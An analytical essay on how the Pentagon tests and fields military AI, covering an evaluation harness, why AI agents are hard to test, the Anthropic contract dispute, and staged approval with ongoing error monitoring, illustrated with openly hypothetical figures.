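Trump's June memo gave the Pentagon, working through the director of the National Security Agency, and the director of national intelligence 120 days to submit standard test methods. It also called for plans for an AI test range, if Congress pays for one. War on the Rocks complains that the memo named no office to take charge of assurance and provided no money for it. This is slightly unfair given the work ordered on test methods, but those methods will be of little use without people to apply them.

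### The guidebook and the evaluation harness

The Department of Defense concedes in its 2025 guidebook that traditional comprehensive testing is no longer feasible for many AI components. It recommends testing earlier and more often, and using formal methods, which rely on mathematical proof. For example, engineers could prove that a simple program around a recogniser will never release a weapon outside a permitted area, whatever the recogniser reports, provided the position data are correct. They could not prove that the recogniser will identify every launcher.

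The guidebook, like the manual on operational testing, leaves generative AI for later, so testers have the least guidance on the models that Hegseth wants in use within 30 days.

In March 2026 the Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the military, and the intelligence director's office asked companies to propose an evaluation "harness". The journalist Michael Peck describes it as a common test system that the government could plug any company's model into. It would simulate failing networks, automatically attack the models with misleading inputs, and compare people alone, AI alone and the two together.

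The following made-up results, the share of tasks done correctly, show why all three are necessary.

| | Good network | Degraded network |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 70% | 62% |
| AI alone | 85% | 40% |
| People with AI | 88% | 50% |

Crews do best with the AI when the network is good, but when it is degraded they do worse than they would alone, because they accept too many of the AI's wrong answers. A test of the AI alone would reveal its drop from 85 to 40 percent, but not that crews fail to adjust. A commander who saw the whole table could tell crews to stop using the AI when the network is degraded.

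It is unclear whether anyone has built the harness. Proposals were due on 24 March, and no award or finished system appears to be public. In August, War on the Rocks wrote that the Pentagon still relied on vendors' own benchmarks and had no independent system for checking whether Maven had improved.

Even with a finished harness, people would have to take part in the tests. Testers would need about 270 tasks in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference between 62 and 50 percent. At ten minutes a task, testing each new model with a crew on both networks would take 90 hours. If the Pentagon used six models for 50 missions and each vendor released an update every three months, testing every update for every mission would take 108,000 hours a year, the work of about 60 full-time staff. That is more people than the operational test office now has, but a very small share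 of the department's three million.

### Agents that change between tests

AI agents are harder to test than models that only answer questions. Richard and colleagues reviewed 240 documented testing practices and found that these depend on eight assumptions about the system under test, all of which agents weaken. They sort the assumptions into four groups:

- Specifiability: testers can describe in advance what the system may receive and do. An agent chooses which databases to search and which tools to use, so it may consult a source in the field that no tester tried.
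- Stability: the system behaves next month as it did in the test. An agent that remembers earlier work may not, even if nobody has updated it.
- Composability: if the parts work, the whole works. Two agents can each produce a sensible plan that sends the same tanker aircraft to different places.
- Supervisability: an operator can follow what the system is doing and step in. This becomes harder when agents pass work to one another faster than a person can read.

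Their study reviews methods and does not measure how often agents fail, but it explains how a programme could complete every required test and still know little about how its agent will behave in the field. Current methods cannot support a claim as broad as "the agent is reliable in battle management". Richard and colleagues think testers could support narrower claims as methods mature, for instance about a defined mission or about how much results vary from run to run. If an agent gets the same task 20 times and recommends one plan 14 times and another 6 times, a single run would show only one of the two plans.

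They also recommend that test evidence expire and that someone be responsible for renewing it. They leave the question of how well people can supervise agents for later research.

### The dispute with Anthropic

Hegseth's strategy also requires AI contracts to allow "any lawful use". Anthropic refused contract changes that would have removed its safeguards against using Claude in fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon responded by declaring the company a supply chain risk. A US appeals court had upheld the blacklisting by 1 October, according to a headline in C4ISRNET's *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (2026).

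The Pentagon believes that elected leaders and commanders, who are accountable for military operations, should decide how the military uses AI. It also worries that commanders cannot depend on a model that its maker might withdraw during a war. Trump's June memo therefore requires that no company be able to disable a system troops depend on, or materially change it without the government's approval. Because material changes would need approval, testers would also know when to retest.

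Permission to use a model for any lawful purpose does not show that it is reliable enough for a particular one. War on the Rocks accepts that leaving such policy decisions to companies is a problem, but argues that the Pentagon's weak testing undermines its claim that it alone should make them. The Pentagon could strengthen its case by publishing the tests a model must pass before it has any part in an autonomous weapon.

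In May the Pentagon raised the number of frontier AI vendors cleared for its most secret networks from one to eight. They include OpenAI, Google and Oracle, according to ExecutiveGov's *Steve Feinberg Issues DOW Memo on AI Classification Pilot*. Oracle is mainly a database and cloud company, so the eight vendors may not supply eight different models.

With several vendors, the Pentagon can replace one without losing the capability and compare their models on the same task. But each model fails differently, so analysts who have learned when to doubt Claude would have to learn again with its replacement. Testers also have more models to examine, with no matching increase in staff.

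### Whether delay or haste costs more

The case for fielding AI quickly is strongest when troops are already dying for lack of a tool. Suppose software that warns bases of drone attacks would save two lives a month, and a six-month test might find a fault that would otherwise kill 50 people. Waiting six months would mean 12 more deaths, so testing first saves lives on average only if the chance of finding such a fault is above 24 percent (12 / 50). If testers could find the same fault in one month, the threshold would be 4 percent (2 / 50). A better-staffed test office could therefore save lives by shortening tests.

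In peacetime the software is not yet saving lives, so a delay does much less harm. Hegseth would reply that the military has to learn before a war begins. He wants to put AI in operators' hands, collect their feedback within days, and update it faster than an enemy can adapt. Stanley argues that slowing down while China continues would be "unilateral disarmament", as MeriTalk reports. The old process was also very slow. A single security authorisation can take 12 to 18 months, by which time a vendor may have replaced the model several times.

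Operators find faults that testers miss, as the jamming of Anduril's drones in Ukraine showed. But their feedback cannot replace tests in which someone knows the right answers, because a crew that notices a drone falling may never notice a false sentence in a plausible report.

A War on the Rocks article argues that fielding AI hastily can defeat its own purpose, because operators learn to distrust a model when nobody has established where it fails, and then work around it. The article gives no example of a unit that gave up on a language model for this reason. GenAI.mil's user numbers suggest that rejection is not the main problem at present, though much of that use may be office work, where mistakes do less harm. The risk that operators will accept fluent but wrong answers seems more urgent than the risk that they will reject the model.

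### Fielding in stages

The Pentagon could approve a model for one mission at a time and expand its use as evidence comes in, which would be a middle course between a year of testing and none. For example, if Central Command wanted a language model to flag outdated records in target files, the Pentagon could first approve it for that use alone.

| Stage | What happens | Condition for continuing |
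|---|---|---|
| Test for the mission | The model checks 300 old files with known answers, half with documents missing or contradictory | It finds an agreed share of the outdated records in each half, with few false alarms |
| Limited fielding | Two staffs use it for a month, and analysts still check every file themselves | Analysts catch most of the errors that supervisors plant in its output |
| Wider fielding | All staffs use it, and independent reviewers check a random sample of files | The error rate stays below a set limit, and someone renews the approval every three months |
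| Update | The new version checks the stored files, plus some new ones | It does no worse than the old version on either complete or damaged files |

The first stage could fit within Hegseth's 30 days if the files were ready. During the second, the staffs would learn from real use without depending on the model.

The Pentagon already accepts part of this approach for defences against drones. A memo Hegseth signed in September allows interim or time-limited approvals when tests indicate a low or manageable risk, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. Commanders must weigh the risk of delay against the risk of using the equipment. The services may not repeat a safety review unless a material change creates a new risk. A new version of a language model should count as such a change.

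In the third stage, sample size determines how soon reviewers notice a problem. Suppose the model checks 200 files a day and reviewers re-examine 5 percent of them, or 300 a month. If the model is wrong on 2 percent of files, reviewers will find about 6 errors a month. If a change in the enemy's behaviour raises the rate to 6 percent, they will find about 18. An alarm set at 12 errors a month would catch that rise about 95 percent of the time and go off by mistake in about 2 percent of ordinary months.

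But a month is too long to wait in a war. The air campaign against Iran lasted 38 days, and the model would make about 360 errors in a month at the higher rate. If reviewers checked half the files at the start of a war and after each update, they would check 300 files in three days.

They also need to know which version produced each error. Since September, the Pentagon has required its software teams to keep a similar record of the models and versions they use to write or test software. A person must also approve AI-written changes to safety-critical functions (MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*).

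Contracts would have to give the Pentagon enough access to retest each version. If an agent keeps a memory, the Pentagon should also retest it with its stored files at fixed intervals, even if the vendor has changed nothing, because those files may have changed its behaviour.
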